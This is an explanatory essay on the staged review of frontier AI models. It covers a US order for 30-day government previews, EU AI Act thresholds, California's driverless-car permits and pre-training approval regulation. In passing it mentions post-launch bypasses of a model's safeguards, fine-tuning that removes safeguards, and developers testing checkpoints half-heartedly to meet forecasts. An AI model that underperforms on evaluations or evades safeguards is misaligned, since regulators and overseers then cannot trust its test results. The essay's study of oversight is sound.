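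Critics also worried about favouritism. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already suing the government after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Published criteria would make it easier to test whether the directive was retaliation, which the lawsuit alone doesn't prove.

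### Why 20 partners and 30 days?

The 30-day figure was a political compromise. An early draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and technology companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Neither side appears to have published a calculation of how long the tests would take. There also seems to be no published reason for limiting GPT-5.6 to 20 partners.

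The number of partners means little unless we also know how much they use the model. If GPT-5.6's partners used it as heavily as the 20 companies in Heron's Plan A, they completed 10,000 tasks a day, or 130,000 over the 13-day preview. They would have had a 73% chance of encountering a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. If they noticed only one failure in five, their chance of noticing one would have been 23%. They would have needed 30 days for a 95% chance of encountering such a failure and 150 days for a 95% chance of noticing one.

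The Fable 5 case is a rough check on the 30-day period. Investigating one bypass, building a new classifier, having the government test it and reaching a decision took 18 days, from the directive to the end of the controls. A 14-day review would have been too short. A 30-day review allows one such cycle, but not a second if the repair fails, and a 90-day review allows five. One case under intense pressure is weak evidence, but it is more relevant to the length of a review than the midpoint of a negotiation is.

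A longer review would still miss some problems. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards. Three days after the launch, the government had a report from Amazon describing a bypass. Even if the bypass was minor, reviewers should expect outsiders to find something new as soon as a model is public, and plan the first stage so that the developer can respond.

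### What followed by December

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished, but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself isn't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for publication in September. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

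Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but developers need to know the thresholds to plan their steps. If Heron's developer doesn't know whether the limit on a hacking test is 50% or 70%, it can't calculate how far the next model may advance before needing a review. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask whether a model is covered, though asking is easier for companies with staff in Washington.

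On 29 September, six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A task force announced on 4 October has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. These commitments could improve the evidence available at a safety review, but none of the announced milestones limits the size of a release or sets a minimum time between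 stages.

### The European Union's thresholds and trigger points

The EU's AI Act doesn't limit how many people may receive a new model. Article 51 sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model exceeding this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

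The Commission can also designate other models, and one of the Act's criteria is how widely a model is available. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. It sets no compute threshold above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider of a model trained with 100 times as much compute has the same basic duties.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out how much compute trained the original, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

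For example, if Heron took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the one-third limit would be 10²⁵ FLOP. A bank that fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the limit, while a company that adds 1.1 × 10²⁵ would exceed it. The limit is equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.33x. This is much lower than the 2x to 6x in the rules that developers once used, but it isn't directly comparable because this test decides who has the legal duties. The test also counts only compute, so someone could fine-tune away Heron's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the limit.

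The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to regulating steps. Its safety chapter, also from July 2025, asks developers to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, in addition to a full risk assessment before release. Developers may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what the model can do, such as use tools), but they have to describe and justify their choices in a written framework.

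This list covers several changes that a compute multiplier would miss. If Heron's developer chose a tenfold increase in the token budget as a trigger point, its sales team could not let customers use 100 million tokens per task without another evaluation. Another trigger could be the first time Heron is allowed to send email. But the Code doesn't set values for these triggers, so one developer could schedule an evaluation for every 10,000 new users and another for every 10 million.

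The Code treats phased access as one possible safeguard. Its examples include limiting a model to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights at first. It doesn't specify the size of the first group or how much monitoring should come before the next group gets access. In most cases, developers must also update their report on a top model at least every six months. At the recent pace, time horizons could grow 2.8x between updates.

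### California's driverless cars

California already regulates self-driving cars in steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The permits specify where and in what conditions the cars may drive, so they mostly limit what the cars may do, although regulators can also limit the number of cars.

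On 10 August 2023, the commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had wanted a more gradual expansion. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

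Halving the fleet should have roughly halved the expected number of collisions during the investigation, while the remaining cars continued to produce evidence. This partial rollback could not make any single crash less severe. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information.

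The second reason matters as much for AI as the first. Regulators who approve a step based on a company's own records need to be able to trust those records, and may reasonably reduce the step to zero if they can't.

Later expansions required new approvals. In January 2024, Waymo asked the commission for permission to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Commission staff suspended the request in February for further review, then approved it on 1 March despite objections from local governments. In November 2025, the DMV approved a much larger driving area across the Bay Area and Southern California. Each approval added territory, but the regulators did not use a fixed growth factor or require a particular crash rate beforehand.

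In 2025, the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury would rule out only rates above one in about 17,000 miles, which is 78 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Testing at that scale would expose common faults such as blocked junctions but provide almost no evidence about rare injuries. An AI regulator that required 50,000 test conversations would have the same problem.

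Cars are easier to regulate in stages than AI models. A DMV inspector can count them, they stay on the roads listed in the permit, and someone usually witnesses a crash. A developer can start another 10,000 copies of an AI agent in an afternoon, and a user in one country can use it to act on computers in another.

### Approval before training

The strictest option is approval regulation, under which a company can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator accepts experimental evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) applies this to AI models whose planned training exceeds a large compute threshold. It is based mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and works as follows:

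1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. This sets out details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and checks on safety and security.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
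4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

The developer has to predict the model's capabilities within a tolerance before the run starts. Suppose Heron's developer predicts that a successor will score 52% on the hacking test, with a tolerance of 5 points. The regulator could approve the run, since even 57% is below the 60% believed dangerous. If the developer predicts 50% for the halfway point and the model scores 58%, the developer has shown that it doesn't understand the run well enough to continue, and it should stop even though the score is still below the danger level.

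This requirement limits the size of a step indirectly. If the developer could predict the result only to within 10 points, the successor might score 62%, and the regulator would have to refuse. The developer could then propose a smaller run, which should be easier to predict. Limiting steps this way seems better than setting one multiplier for every model, because the allowed step grows as forecasting improves.

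Forecasting is still poor in some areas, as the sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A developer might also meet its target by testing a checkpoint half-heartedly, so the regulator would need to do its own elicitation. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints under any system of regulation, to show whether training is progressing predictably.

The regulator would also need enough time. The United States took decades to settle how long it should have to review a new drug. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug. After another drug caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required clinical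 trials.

The rule for unfinished reviews may matter more than the length of the review period. Under the voluntary American framework, a developer can release its model after 30 days even if government testers haven't finished. Under approval regulation, the developer has to wait until the review is complete. This protects the public when the regulator is overworked, but a slow agency could hold back a safe and useful model for months.

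*Certified Safe* lists this burden as one of five main challenges. The others are secret or unauthorised use, writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments to test them, and relying on a compute threshold to decide which models to cover. Internal deployment is a particular problem because a developer that is denied permission to sell a model could still use it in its own research. Requiring approval before training would let the regulator inspect the developer's security and monitoring before the model exists, but only if the planned run is large enough to be covered.
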